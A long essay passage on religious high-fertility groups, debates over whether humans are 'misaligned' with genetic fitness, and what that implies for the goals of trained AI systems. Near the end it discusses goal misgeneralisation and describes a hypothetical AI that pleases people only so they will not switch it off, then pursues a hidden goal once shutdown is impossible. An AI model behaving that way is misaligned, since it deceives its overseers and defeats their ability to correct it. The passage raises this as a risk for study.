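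Very early births account for the Icelandic pattern, and many early births are probably unplanned. Suppose Marta had been more impulsive at twenty and had often forgotten her pill. She might have had a baby at twenty-one, leaving her more time to have others. Any genes that contributed to her forgetfulness would have spread, even though her desire for children was no stronger. Selection can also act through biology. A woman with endometriosis may want children very much and have none. If this happens often enough, variants that raise the risk of the disease will become rarer.

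Educated people may want families about as large as other people's but start too late to have them, so selection against education doesn't show that they have given up on reproduction.

Now that contraception is available, a heritable desire for babies affects family size more than it did in 1750. If selection kept favouring this desire for long enough, people would come to want more children, though they would still be pursuing a proxy for genetic fitness.

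## Will groups with large families reverse the decline in births?

Genetic selection alone would probably need one to five centuries to add half a child to the average family. Religious communities that teach their children to want large families might raise birth rates sooner, because parents can pass on a way of life through upbringing as well as genes. If most of the children stay, the community keeps growing while the population around it shrinks, and eventually its birth rate becomes the national one. Writers who expect this usually have in mind groups such as the Amish of North America and the Haredim (ultra-Orthodox Jews) of Israel.

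### How fast are the Amish and the Haredim growing?

The Amish are a Christian community who travel by horse and buggy and limit their use of modern technology. Elizabethtown College's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 of them lived in North America in June 2026, 32 per cent more than in 2017. Very few outsiders join. Families have five or more children on average, and the retention rate, the share of children raised Amish who join the church as young adults, is at least 85 per cent. Stone and Anderson found a total fertility rate of just over six, with nearly the same result from a US Census Bureau survey and a separate database on the Amish.

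The Amish population is usually estimated to double about every 20 years. Since 2017 it has grown by an average of 3.1 per cent a year, which would double it in 22 years. In the most recent year it grew by 10,245 people, or 2.5 per cent, which would double it in 28 years. One year of data is too little to establish a slowdown, particularly since Elizabethtown College pieces together its estimates from almanacs, directories and newspaper correspondents.

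Haredi life centres on religious study. Only about half of Haredi men have jobs, and many families live mainly on the wife's earnings. In *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025*, Cahaner and Malach (2025) count 1,452,350 Haredim, or 14.3 per cent of Israel's population. In *State of Haredi Society Annual Report 2025*, Regev and Miletzky (2026) count 1.31 million, or 12.9 per cent. They identify Haredim with an algorithm that combines schooling, residence and other data, and think the usual estimates are too high.

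In both reports, Haredi fertility fell by about one child per woman in twenty years. Regev and Miletzky find a peak of 7.3 births per woman in 2003 and 6.2 in both 2020 and 2023. Cahaner and Malach give 7.5 for 2003–2005 and 6.5 for 2021–2023. Other Jewish women in Israel have 2.2 or 2.3. Fertility also varies widely among Haredi women. Hasidic women, whose communities each follow a religious leader called a rebbe, have 7.0 children, while Sephardic women, from families of Middle Eastern and North African origin, have 5.3. Haredi women in Tel Aviv have 3.4.

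Regev and Miletzky suggest that housing costs, cuts in child allowances and women's move into more demanding jobs explain the decline in Haredi fertility. Haredim are also marrying later. About 35 per cent of those aged 18 to 24 were married in 2024, down from 46 per cent ten years earlier. *Israel 2025* (2025), by the Taub Center, an Israeli policy institute, projects that Haredi completed fertility will fall to 4.3 children per woman by the end of the 2030s. That projection relies on births to women now in their twenties, so it will be too low if many of them are delaying children rather than having fewer.

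### What retention does to growth

A group's growth per generation is roughly

growth = (children per woman ÷ 2) × share of children who stay.

The formula divides by two because every child has two parents. It ignores deaths before adulthood and people who join from outside. For the Amish, with six children and 85 per cent retention, it gives 3 × 0.85 = 2.55, so each generation is about two and a half times as large as the one before. If a generation lasts 28 years, the population doubles every 21 years, which is close to the usual estimate.

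A group grows when the result is above 1. With six children per woman, it does so if more than one third of the children stay, so the Amish could lose six in every ten and still grow. The table applies the formula to other figures. For the Haredim it uses Regev and Miletzky's estimate that 13.5 per cent of young people leave.

| Group | Children per woman | Share who stay | Growth per generation |
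|---|---|---|---|
| Amish, 2026 | 6 | 85% | 2.55 |
| Haredim, 2023 | 6.2 | 86.5% | 2.7 |
| Haredim, if fertility falls to 4.3 | 4.3 | 86.5% | 1.9 |
| Hutterites, mid-twentieth century | 10 | 98% | 4.9 |
| Hutterites, 1990 | 4.8 | 85% (assumed) | 2.0 |

Even with 4.3 children per woman, the Haredim would nearly double each generation. At 85 per cent retention, a group stops growing only when its fertility falls to about 2.35 (2 ÷ 0.85).

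The Amish will take a long time to affect the American birth rate, because only about one American in 800 is Amish. If Amish women went on having six children on average and other American women 1.6, the national average would return to 2.1 when the Amish made up about 11 per cent of the population. If the rest of the population stayed the same size, that would take roughly 130 years if the Amish population doubled every 20 years, and about 190 years if it doubled every 28.

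Israel is much further along. Its official statisticians have forecast that Haredim will make up 32 per cent of the population in 2065. Regev and Miletzky expect 23 per cent if Haredi fertility holds at 6.2 births per woman, and 18 per cent if it averages 5. But a growing Haredi share doesn't guarantee higher national fertility. If the share rose from 13 to 18 per cent while Haredi fertility fell from 6.2 to 4.3 and everyone else's from 2.4 to 2.0, roughly as the Taub Center projects, the national average would fall from about 2.9 to 2.4.

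### How Hutterite families shrank

Like the Amish, the Hutterites have Anabaptist origins, but they live in colonies that own property in common. They became a benchmark for demographers because their families once had about ten children. Their births per woman began falling in the 1960s and had dropped to 4.8 by 1990, according to Anabaptist World's *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*.

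Hutterite fertility has probably fallen further since. The first detailed census counted 58,392 Hutterites in 2024, up from somewhere between 47,092 and 55,352 in 2009. That is growth of 5 to 24 per cent in 15 years, while the Amish would have grown by about 60 per cent at their recent pace. At this rate the Hutterite population would multiply by 1.1 to 1.5 over a 28-year generation, well below the 2.0 that 4.8 children per woman and 85 per cent retention would produce. If 85 per cent do stay, the growth implies about 2.6 to 3.5 children per woman. The estimate is rough, but Hutterite fertility can't be far above the level at which the population would stop growing.

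Researchers have attributed slower Hutterite population growth to later marriage, smaller families and more people leaving. *Trends in Cohort Fertility of the Dariusleut Hutterite Population* separates some of these causes for the Dariusleut, one of the three main Hutterite branches, using women born between 1901 and 1965. Women born in the early 1930s were the first to have far fewer children than those before them, and later marriage couldn't account for a drop that large. The main change was fewer births to married women after age 30. This is consistent with couples stopping once they had as many children as they wanted, although the study did not establish the cause.

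Steven Nolt, who directed the census, wonders whether housing contributed to the decline. Colonies build to a standard plan with limited space, whereas an Amish family can add a room. Growth is also expensive for a colony, which has to buy land and put up buildings for a new one when it nears 150 people. At mid-century birth rates, that would have happened about every twelve years. Colonies therefore had good reason to welcome smaller families, though nobody has shown that this caused the decline.

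The Hutterites kept their faith and common property, and most of their children stayed in the community. Anabaptist World reports that retention was 98 per cent into the 1970s and that Nolt thinks it is now similar to that of other Plain groups, which for the Amish means 85 to 90 per cent. So a religious community can keep most of its members for generations and still lose its high birth rate.

### Why some models predict a recovery

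People from large families tend to have larger families themselves, and some researchers conclude that low fertility can't last. Kolk, Cownden and Enquist (2014), in *Correlations in fertility across generations*, built a model in which people inherit a preference for large or small families from their parents but learn their way of life from everyone around them. At the start, 80 per cent would prefer a small family, but everyone has a large one because no one knows of an alternative. Once a small-family way of life appears, it spreads quickly among those who like it, and the birth rate falls sharply. People who know about the alternative and still have many children then make up a growing share of each generation, and fertility eventually rises again.

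In the model in *The cultural evolution of fertility decline*, fertility stays low only if new lifestyles that favour small families keep appearing at a high rate. Some people who resist one of these lifestyles may adopt the next.

The economists Collins and Page (2018), in *The heritability of fertility makes world population stabilization unlikely*, applied a similar idea to the United Nations' population forecasts. The UN assumed that once a country's fertility has finished falling to a low level, it fluctuates around a fixed long-term average. Collins and Page replaced this assumption with the breeder's equation, applied to family size. They assumed that the number of children per woman follows a Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of random events, which means that the average child's mother has one more child than the average woman. They set heritability at 0.3, the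 middle of the range from twin and family studies, so fertility in their model rises by 0.3 children per generation.

On these assumptions, North American fertility reaches 2.67 by 2095–2100, compared with 1.85 in the UN's model, and European fertility reaches 2.46 instead of 1.83. World fertility reaches 2.21 instead of 1.82, and the world's population in 2100 reaches 12.4 billion instead of 11.3 billion.

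The rise in fertility that Collins and Page projected is probably too fast. The studies of British families suggest a heritability of 0.1 to 0.2 at most, and actual family sizes in rich countries vary less than a Poisson distribution implies, because so many couples have exactly two children. With a heritability of 0.15 and the spread of family sizes used earlier, the breeder's equation gives a gain of about 0.11 children per generation, a little over a third of theirs. World fertility has also already fallen to about the level they projected for the end of the century. But most of that error comes from the decline in poorer countries, which they modelled in the same way as the UN, so it is weak evidence against the inheritance part of their model.

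Evidence from real families is mixed. Collins and Page cite a Danish study of people born in 1968–69, in which the 8.8 per cent with four or more siblings had 15.1 per cent of the births up to the end of 1994. The parents were only about 26 by then, so the figure partly reflects people from big families having children earlier. The economist Tom Vogl found that as a country's fertility approaches replacement level, the link between parents' and children's family sizes gets stronger and begins to push the national birth rate up. *Is the Family Size of Parents and Children Still Related?* reports that the link has weakened in France, where, after adjusting for social and economic factors, it was half as strong among women born in the 1960s as among those born in the late 1920s.

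### Why others expect no recovery

Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022), in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth*, reply that the existence of a high-fertility group, even one that passes its habits on, guarantees nothing. They count only mothers and daughters. Suppose that women of the high-fertility type have F daughters each, that a share p of those daughters keep the type, and that nobody switches into it. The group shrinks whenever

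p × F < 1.

Their example uses the same retention arithmetic, but counts daughters instead of halving the number of children, and it also allows people to join the high-fertility group. High-fertility women have 1.2 daughters on average, and low-fertility women have 0.33. Four fifths of the daughters of high-fertility women keep their mothers' type, and a quarter of the daughters of low-fertility women become high-fertility. The whole population still shrinks in the long run, by a little over 1 per cent per generation, even though family size runs strongly in families and high-fertility women have more children than they need to replace themselves.

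The example shows that resemblance between parents and children is not enough to infer a recovery. But it doesn't describe the Amish, who have about three daughters per woman, 85 per cent of whom stay Amish, so p × F is about 2.55. The Haredi figure is higher still. If birth rates stay anywhere near today's, weak transmission can't stop either group from growing.

Groups with large families may not reverse the decline in births, because their own fertility is falling too. Arenberg and colleagues looked at how many children women had by the age of 30 in 48 mostly poor and middle-income countries, which account for about 60 per cent of the world's births. The number fell in all but two. It also fell in all 16 groups of Indian women they compared, divided by region, religion, schooling and whether they lived in a town. In the United States, women who attend religious services have more children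 than those who don't, but completed fertility fell by about 20 per cent in both groups between women born in the 1940s and those born in the 1970s. Meanwhile, the share of Americans who call themselves religious dropped from 57 per cent in 1988 to 43 per cent in 2019.

They also object specifically to Collins and Page's model, in which the only thing that affects the next generation's fertility in a country with low birth rates is the last generation's fertility. The birth rate in such countries should therefore always be rising, but in most rich countries it has fallen or stayed low for the last half century.

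Two of the team, Dean Spears and Michael Geruso, argue in *With a Whimper* (2023) that birth rates now normal in much of the world would shrink the population faster than most people realise. Their book for general readers, *After the Spike* (2025), has a chapter titled "Depopulation won't fix itself". According to a review in Reason, they also dispute the idea that high-fertility cultures will prevent depopulation by passing on their habits.

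### Can a group's fertility stay high?

The disagreement is mainly about whether families in the growing groups will stay large as conditions keep changing. Collins and Page's forecast assumes that no new way of life or change in circumstances will push fertility down again, and they admit that history could be read as a series of such changes. They are still optimistic about the forecast because people in rich countries already have almost complete control over births, nearly all children survive, and most women work. Some families have gone on having many children through all of this, so a new influence would have to be of a different kind to affect them.

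The record of high-fertility groups favours the critics. In the 1970s Israel's Arab citizens had more children than the Haredim, with a peak of 6.2 births per woman, but by 2022 they had only 2.6. A demographer who applied the retention formula to them in 1973 would have predicted enormous growth, since very few people leave an ethnic group. Hutterite fertility fell about as steeply. Even the Amish may be influenced by their neighbours. Marginal Revolution's *How Long Until We’re All Amish?* (2018) compares estimates for the settlement around Geauga, Ohio, with national figures and finds that fertility there closely followed the American rate as it fell, though from a much higher level.

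The Haredim are the best evidence that a determined community can raise its birth rate in a modern economy, at least for a few decades. According to Regev and Miletzky, their fertility was 4.8 children per woman in 1955 and rose for nearly fifty years, while Israel grew rich and the pill became available. The rise came as the ideal of a society of full-time religious scholars took hold. Fertility among Hasidic women has also held at about 7 since 2020.

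As these groups grow, they may find it harder to keep having large families. The state supports Haredi families through child allowances and payments to religious students, and the burden on other taxpayers grows as the Haredi share of the population rises. Amish families need farmland or local work, and they depend on an exemption that lets their children leave school before 16. A commenter in *Retrospective on Shall the Religious Inherit the Earth*, an online discussion of a book by the political scientist Eric Kaufmann, points out that farmland around Lancaster, Pennsylvania, is already getting harder to buy and that some people want to end the school exemption.

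The same commenter questions which traits selection favors when some people leave a strict community in each generation. Those who stay may differ genetically from those who leave in conformity, conscientiousness or liking for community life, but not in how much they want children. If so, the Amish would have many children only as long as their community expects it. A change in the community's norms could then spread quickly, since its members would be unusually willing to follow it.

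I therefore expect the Amish and the Haredim to make up a much larger share of their countries' populations in fifty years, but either group could restore its country's birth rate only if its families stayed large for much longer. Hutterite families shrank by half in about thirty years.

### Does having a large family for religious reasons count?

Groups with large families pass on many copies of their genes. An Amish woman with six children passes on an average of three copies of each of her genes, nearly three times the world average.

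Few of these parents are likely to be thinking about genes. Regev and Miletzky trace the Haredi ideal of a large family to the biblical commandment "Be fruitful and multiply" and to the belief that the extended family is the foundation of community life. Following the commandment has much the same effect on births as a wish to spread one's genes, but requires no knowledge of genetics.

Retention measures how well a group's way of life reproduces itself, but its members' genetic fitness also depends on descendants who leave. If one of an Amish couple's six children leaves the church and has two children, the church loses that branch of the family, but the branch counts as much toward the couple's fitness as any other of the same size. Conversely, converts' children add to a community's numbers without passing on the genes of anyone already in it. Regev and Miletzky estimate that 1.5 per cent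 of young non-Haredi Jews become Haredi.

The speed of the changes also suggests that culture, not genes, is the main cause. Hutterite families halved in size in about one generation and Haredi families grew by half in two, much faster than genes can change in a population. This matters for the recovery argument because a genetic tendency towards large families would spread slowly but be hard to lose, whereas a norm can spread through a country in a century or disappear within a lifetime.

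If Marta had grown up in an Amish settlement with the same genes and temperament, she might have married at 21 and had six children by 38. Her sister would probably have had six as well, without needing a loan. Marta would have had the same drives that made her want a baby at 34, but her neighbours' expectations would have determined when she started having children and when she stopped.

Religious norms also leave out things a fitness maximiser would do. The commandment to multiply applies within marriage, so a devout man with eight children probably doesn't think he has a duty to donate sperm.

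## By what measure have humans succeeded or failed at genetic fitness?

An Amish woman with six children passes on nearly three times as many gene copies as the average woman. But there are eight billion humans, an extraordinary number for a large animal. In the debate over AI, some writers take this large population as proof that humans succeeded at genetic fitness, and others take small families as proof that they failed. The two groups agree on most of the facts and disagree mainly about which measure to use.

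### Copies across the species

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI, measures a species' genetic fitness by how many copies of its genes exist. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (Cannell, 2023), he scores a typical great ape species at 1 and humans at over 10,000. That ratio is about right, since there are about eight billion humans and a few hundred thousand each of chimpanzees and gorillas.

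Cannell sets a low bar for success, since he counts only extinction or something close to it as failure, for example a species that became so clever that it stopped reproducing. He accepts that nobody could be around to observe the failure of their own species, but argues that if other species had often failed this way, we should find traces, such as the ruins of cities built by the ancestors of elephants. The missing ruins are weak evidence, though, because, as a reader replied, human-level intelligence may be rare, in which case humans are the only test case.

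He also thinks it doesn't matter that most people have far fewer children than they could. In many species only a small fraction of individuals reproduce, and selection can't work unless some reproduce less than others. He doesn't think a species has to come near the maximum to succeed, just as a man with $100 billion is rich without owning all the world's wealth.

The count is a fair measure of results, but it doesn't show that human desires are aimed at producing those results. Another reader suggested total body mass as a measure of evolutionary success and pointed out that only cattle exceed humans on it, because people breed them for food. Their greater mass doesn't show that cattle are better than people at pursuing fitness.

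In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a written debate with Cannell, his main critic also argues that people invented technology for their own reasons, and that the extra gene copies are a side effect that may not last. Cannell replies that calling the success temporary assumes a future nobody has seen. He is right that a forecast can't count as a failure that has already happened. But we can judge what people want today without a forecast, and very few of those who developed fertilisers and vaccines were trying to multiply human DNA.

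### Copies or shares?

The most serious objection to Cannell's measure is that natural selection favours genes that become more common relative to the alternatives in the same population, not genes that are simply numerous. The critic imagines two genes. Gene A makes its carriers reproduce slightly more than others, but every copy of it makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B does the reverse, making its carriers reproduce slightly less than others and the whole species slightly more. Gene A spreads to the whole species and gene B disappears, even if the species then dies out.

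Some numbers make this easier to see. Suppose a million organisms reproduce without mating, and a share p of them carry gene A. Non-carriers leave

1 − 0.2p

surviving offspring each, and carriers leave 0.1 more. When nobody has the gene, the population is stable. When half have it, carriers leave 1.0 offspring and the rest leave 0.9, so the gene's share rises from 50 to 52.6 per cent while the population falls by 5 per cent. Once everyone has it, each organism leaves only 0.9 offspring, so the population shrinks by a tenth every generation. After fifty more generations it has lost over 99 per cent of its members, and all the survivors carry the winning gene.

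Kaj Sotala, who writes about AI risk and psychology, gives a similar textbook example from nature in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (Sotala, 2023). Some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours, which weaken and die. Trees replace the bushes, but they use a lot of energy to build trunks and they shade one another, so the population produces less fruit than the bushes did.

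Cannell answers with the example of a gene that cuts a population from a million to ten while raising its own share to 100 per cent. The gene would get a perfect score for relative frequency, but he thinks everyone would call it an evolutionary failure. His critics agree about the score but reject his conclusion. Selection has no foresight, so nothing in the process rules out such a gene. They point to gene drives, stretches of DNA that pass to more than half of a carrier's offspring and can spread even when they harm the carrier.

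Cannell also argues that selection acts on groups and species as well as on individuals, so a population badly harmed by a selfish gene loses out to others. He cites bodies' defences against DNA that copies itself at their expense. But a simpler explanation for those defences is that the other genes in the same body leave more copies of themselves if they suppress such DNA.

Biologists had a version of this argument decades ago, when the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards claimed that animals evolved to limit their own reproduction so that their group would not outgrow its food supply. Such animals would carry something like gene B. In a comment on *The False Allure of Group Selection*, John Tooby says that mathematical models and empirical tests discredited most thinking of this kind, and he calls this the most important advance in evolutionary biology since Darwin. Selection between groups can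 happen under special conditions, but few biologists think it did much to shape animal bodies or minds.

So the critics are right about what selection favours. But their measure has a limitation too, because it can't rate a whole species. If one gene's share goes up, another's must go down, and average relative fitness is always exactly 1. To say that humans in general are failing, the critics must also compare how many children people have with how many they could have had, and most people fall far short of that.

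### Lasting existence

In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (Grace, 2023), the AI researcher Katja Grace responds to the accusation that, if people cared about spreading their genes, families in this rich age would have fifty children. She argues that natural selection in its broadest sense is not specifically about genes. It favours whatever tends to exist, including memorable ideas, easily copied tools and rocks at the bottom of mountains. By that standard, she thinks humans are doing astonishingly well because they have a decent chance of spreading to other stars and lasting for a very long time, though she also thinks there is a large chance that they will wreck everything first.

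Critics objected that this is group selection again, with "existence" in place of the good of the group. The Robertson–Price identity has no term for how long a species lasts. Grace could reply that she isn't describing how genes change within a species, but then her measure doesn't describe the process that produced human desires.

One reader who agreed with her pointed out that some philosophers of biology already define fitness as persistence, but admitted that it's unclear what makes something the same thing at a later date. Another reader, applying similar logic, concluded that building an AI successor would be a far greater evolutionary success than fathering a thousand children. A measure that ranks a machine with no human genes above a thousand children has little to do with genetic fitness.

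Grace's verdict also depends almost entirely on the future. *Homo sapiens* is about 300,000 years old, and many living species have lasted for millions of years, so humans have not yet done especially well at lasting. Even if humans reach other stars, that won't show that selection gave them a desire to exist. Staying alive helps with almost any goal, so creatures with very different desires would also try to survive.

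### Is fitness the target at all?

Sotala thinks both sides misdescribe what selection does. In his view, selection favours particular traits at particular times, and fitness measures how strongly it favours them. He explains this with an imaginary moth breeder who likes pale moths.

The breeder has 100 moths, and one gene determines their colour. The gene has a light version and a dark version, and each moth has two copies of the gene.

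| Moths | Number | Number the breeder picks |
|---|---|---|
| Two light copies | 36 | 36 |
| One of each | 48 | 36 |
| Two dark copies | 16 | 8 |

If each chosen moth contributes 100 eggs or sperm, 5,400 of the total carry the light version and 2,600 carry the dark one. The original moths had 120 light copies and 80 dark copies, so the light version's fitness is 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45 and the dark version's is 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5. The breeder wanted pale moths, so it would be odd to say that the breeder was trying to produce fit ones. The fitness figures only measure how strongly the breeder's choices favoured paleness. The arithmetic would be the same if birds picked the moths.

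Sotala adds that selection keeps favouring different traits. English peppered moths became darker when factory soot blackened their surroundings, because birds found the pale ones more easily, and became paler again when the air improved. Bacteria can go through a similar cycle. A strain that makes both a poison and its antidote kills off its competitors. Making the poison then wastes energy, so the strain loses that ability. The antidote is now useless, so the strain loses that too, which leaves it vulnerable to the next strain that makes the poison.

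Sotala argues that if the targets of selection were traits, people should be judged on the traits it favoured. These include the desire to have sex, to have children and to protect them, along with many desires that compete with these. Limiting family size isn't new. Among the Ayoreo foragers of Bolivia, 54 of 141 recorded births ended in infanticide, and the Ache of Paraguay killed about a fifth of their children. In his view, people have always weighed children against other things, and modern conditions have only changed how much each one counts.

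One reader objected that infanticide is a terrible substitute for contraception, because the mother still goes through a dangerous and exhausting pregnancy. This is a good reason to think contraception made a real difference, but it doesn't refute Sotala's point that parents limited their families long before contraception existed.

Another critic accepted most of Sotala's biology but rejected the comparison with the breeder. The breeder could have preferred dark moths on a whim, and whichever colour the breeder chose would then have become the fit one. In nature, by contrast, the surroundings change, and the colour that helps moths survive and reproduce becomes common. Whichever colour spreads, it does so because its carriers leave more descendants. This seems right, and it also covers the bacteria, whose traits reverse for the same reason each time. Sotala replied that the human mind still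 never had surviving offspring as its only goal, which is true but concerns drives, not what selection favours.

People would also almost never fail if we judged them by the traits that selection favoured. The kibbutz children who felt no attraction to one another would pass, because an inherited rule worked in them exactly as it had in their ancestors, although it did nothing for their fitness. Sotala's claim is close to what evolutionary psychologists had said for decades, that organisms execute adaptations.

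### Traits or molecules?

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that people may care about passing on some of their traits, but deny that they care about genes. *The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), an online essay, rejects this distinction. "Gene" can mean a stretch of DNA or a unit of heredity, and the essay argues that selection acts on units of heredity. On this view, making more DNA doesn't raise fitness unless it produces more individuals who carry one's traits. If fitness depended on the number of DNA molecules, animals could easily raise it by keeping extra copies of the genome in every cell. They don't, and human red blood cells even discard their nuclei.

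The essay concludes that passing on one's traits is the same as spreading one's genes. Most people want there to be people like themselves in the future, so they want their genes to spread, even if not above everything else.

The point about molecules is sound, with a few exceptions that the essay acknowledges, such as viruses and pieces of DNA that copy themselves within the genome. It also changes how we should interpret the thought experiment in which parents let their son swap his DNA for other molecular machinery. If the new machinery passed his traits on to his children, the parents would lose nothing by agreeing, at least under the essay's definition, so their consent wouldn't show that they were indifferent to their genes.

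The step from wanting people like oneself to exist to wanting one's genes to spread is much weaker. Nearly everything people value in one another, such as language, humour and affection for children, is common to the whole species, while selection acts on the differences between people. Marta may want people in 2200 to fall in love and tell jokes, but her neighbour's great-grandchildren would satisfy that wish as well as her own. To want her genes to spread, she would have to want a larger share of future people to descend from her and her relatives. Some people do want that, but far fewer than want humanity to continue.

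Infertile couples are better evidence for the essay's view, because many of them want a child who resembles both partners. But one or two children satisfy that wish. One reader of the essay said people do "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum" at producing babies.

The author also suggests that a stronger drive to reproduce might have left fewer people alive today, because weaker drives gave people time to build industrial civilisation. Nobody knows how to test this, and the author agreed that it was the most speculative argument in the essay.

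### The same facts on five measures

The table applies each measure to three facts that nobody in the debate disputes.

| Measure | Eight billion people | Births below replacement in rich countries | A parent of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies across the species (Cannell) | Success | Slower growth, a failure only if numbers collapse | Too small to matter |
| Share of the gene pool (his critics) | No verdict | Variants found mostly in those countries become rarer | Slightly below the world average, above average in low-fertility countries, and far below what was possible |
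| Lasting existence (Grace) | Some protection against extinction | A danger only if it continues for centuries | Helps slightly |
| Traits that selection favoured (Sotala) | Not relevant | People still want children, among other things | Success |
| Traits passed on (*The Evolution Argument Sucks*) | Success | Fewer people to inherit the traits | Success |

Measured by relative frequency, a parent of two does better than one might expect. Their relative fitness is 2 ÷ 2.25, or 0.89, against the world average of 2.25 children, and 1.25 in a country where the average is 1.6. Their genes are becoming more common in that country, even though they could have had several more children.

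Many of the disagreements disappear once the terms are clear. One of Cannell's readers guessed that the future will contain about 1 per cent of the human DNA (or something like it) that it could contain, and called that a failure. Cannell called it a success because it is far above zero, and remarked that they seemed to agree apart from terminology. They had chosen different benchmarks, so no discovery about humans could have settled their disagreement.

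The past also can't show what counts as a copy. A reader of Grace's post listed several goals that fit the whole history of life equally well: more copies in DNA, more copies in DNA or accurate simulations, more copies in anything that works like DNA, and more of whatever lasts. So far, success at one has meant success at the others. If people one day move their minds into computers, they will have done very badly by some of these goals and very well by others.

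Whether to judge the species or the individual is partly a matter of definition, but the question being asked can settle it. Cannell treats an animal that leaves no young the same whether a predator ate it or it chose not to breed. His critic thinks the reason is crucial, because an animal that could easily have reproduced and didn't was evidently trying to do something else. The critic is right when the question is whether modern humans pursue genetic fitness, because a head count can't distinguish people who want descendants from people who have them by accident.

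Other disagreements are about evidence. One is over how much selection between groups contributed to human nature, and the evidence mostly favours selection within groups. Another is over what people want. Cannell thinks some people already pursue something very like fitness, such as nobles obsessed with bloodlines and men who go to great lengths to donate sperm. His critic accepts a few such cases but considers them rare. Few men like the prolific Dutch donor are known, which supports the critic, though others may have gone unnoticed.

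Cannell also expects selection to correct any serious failure, because people who don't want children leave few descendants and will be replaced by the descendants of people who do. He is probably right about the direction of change, but a noticeable genetic shift would probably take centuries, and his critics doubt that biological evolution will still be the main force shaping humanity by then.

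By the end of the debate, Cannell's critic no longer thought it made sense to call humans "misaligned" with evolution, because evolution doesn't plan or have goals. He proposed "selection-misaligned" for cases where a process selects very strongly for one thing and produces an agent that tries to achieve something else. Cannell still held that evolution optimises for fitness and that humans had scored very highly on it. "Selection-misaligned" is a narrower term that doesn't require evolution to have goals. It applies to humans if what they try to achieve is different enough from spreading their genes, and wanting two children of one's own is much closer to spreading one's genes than wanting sex or status.

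## What does a partial failure suggest about the goals of trained AI systems?

Most people still want children, love them and spend heavily on them, but they have far fewer than they could. Writers on AI risk care about this because developers can't simply write down what an AI system should want, so they train it instead. A program makes small changes to billions of numbers inside the system, each calculated to improve its score on a task such as predicting text or solving problems. Natural selection also favoured whatever did well at the time. Neither process acts on motives directly, so a system can score well for reasons its developers never intended.

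### The argument from evolution

People state the argument in different ways. Written out in full, it goes roughly like this:

1. Natural selection optimised humans for genetic fitness and nothing else.
2. The people it produced don't aim at fitness. They want proxies such as sex, status and children, which led to fitness in ancestral conditions.
3. When humans became able to transform their own conditions, they kept pursuing the proxies, and their behaviour stopped tracking fitness.
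4. Training optimises an AI system for a target much as selection optimised humans for fitness.
5. So an AI system that does well in training may have other aims, and once it can create new options for itself, its behaviour will depart from the target.

AI researchers call this outcome misgeneralisation. The system keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues something other than what its developers trained it for.

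The second premise is the most secure. The third is too strong, because wanting a child of their own still leads most people to pass on some of their genes. Kaj Sotala, who compared selection to a moth breeder, rejects the first, and many critics of the argument reject the fourth.

A commenter on *Evolution's selection target depends on your weighting* said the human case supports two narrower claims. The first is that a learning process that rewards X won't necessarily produce systems that want X. Every animal is an example, since no animal besides humans understands genetic fitness. The second is that this holds even for a system clever enough to understand X and to know that the process created it. Humans are the only example the commenter knew of. Neither claim depends on whether humans have succeeded as a species.

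These claims are enough to show that an AI intelligent enough to work out what its developers were aiming at won't necessarily adopt that as its own goal. Biologists understand inclusive fitness well but still choose to have small families. The claims don't establish how often a trained system will end up with different goals, or how bad the result would be.

### How far might behaviour drift?

In an exchange with a critic under *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, Sotala separated a weak version of the argument from a strong one. He accepts the weak version, which is that a system trained to pursue a goal in one setting may stop pursuing it when the setting changes a lot, and nobody knows how far it will drift. The strong version is that humans have completely abandoned what selection optimised them for, so we should expect an AI to drift until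 its original goal is unrecognisable.

Sotala thinks the evidence from humans counts against the strong version. He cites a 2022 study in which 22 per cent of people neither had children nor wanted any, so 78 per cent had children or wanted them. He gives more examples of people limiting their families without modern contraception, such as the Tapirapé of central Brazil, who allowed only three children per family. Farmers have tended to want many children because children could work, while foragers, who had to carry them, wanted fewer. Sotala borrows the economist Robin Hanson's suggestion that wealth is returning people to forager habits. If so, people's drives still work as they did, and only their circumstances have changed.

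This explains the drives well but the numbers poorly. The critic bet that even foragers have enough children to replace themselves, which seems safe, since a people who failed to do so for long would have died out. South Korea, at 0.80 births per woman, is far below replacement.

The critic also thought the weak version was the whole argument, and that it was enough to justify concern. Some drives, such as blinking, more or less fix what a person does. Others, such as curiosity, altruism and the fear of death, leave the person to work out how to satisfy them. For most of history nobody could eradicate a disease, but people eventually wiped out smallpox with the same drives and new knowledge. An AI system with abstract drives might also suddenly do things that nobody saw in training.

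The critic worries about a system that makes people happy only because they would otherwise switch it off. Its real goal is something else, perhaps something pointless. Once people can't switch it off, it keeps that goal but no longer has a reason to please them.

Sotala replied that people in the distant past would have understood the campaign against smallpox, because they hated disease too. Modern readers can follow the motives of the characters in Gilgamesh or Homer. He thinks people would generally be happy with the result if an AI's drives carried over to new conditions in the same way.

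I think both are right about their own examples. Eradicating smallpox looks good to us because the drives behind it are ours. In the critic's example, the system never had a drive we would like, and its good behaviour in training hid this. So the main question is what a system learns to want during training, because how far its behaviour drifts afterwards depends on that. Good behaviour in training is weak evidence about what the system wants.

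Sotala is hopeful about training for another reason. Selection gave people a mixture of competing desires, whereas developers could train an AI for a single goal from the start. His example is AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go whose training always rewarded winning. The critic doubted that AlphaGo has a general aim of winning and suspected that it has a collection of habits that cover most positions. Settling this would require better tools for looking inside such programs. Today's chatbots don't fit Sotala's description very well either, because developers train them on several targets in turn, including predicting text, pleasing human raters and solving problems.

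### Reward and the cheese in the corner

Another reader of Sotala's essay applied his point about fitness to reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and receives a numerical reward. In one of the simplest methods, the update after each action is

change = step size × reward × direction,

where the direction is the adjustment that would make the action just taken more likely. A reward of 2 strengthens the action twice as much as a reward of 1. Reward therefore measures how strongly training reinforces an action, much as fitness measured how strongly the breeder's choices favoured pale moths. Nothing in the formula gives the system a desire for reward.

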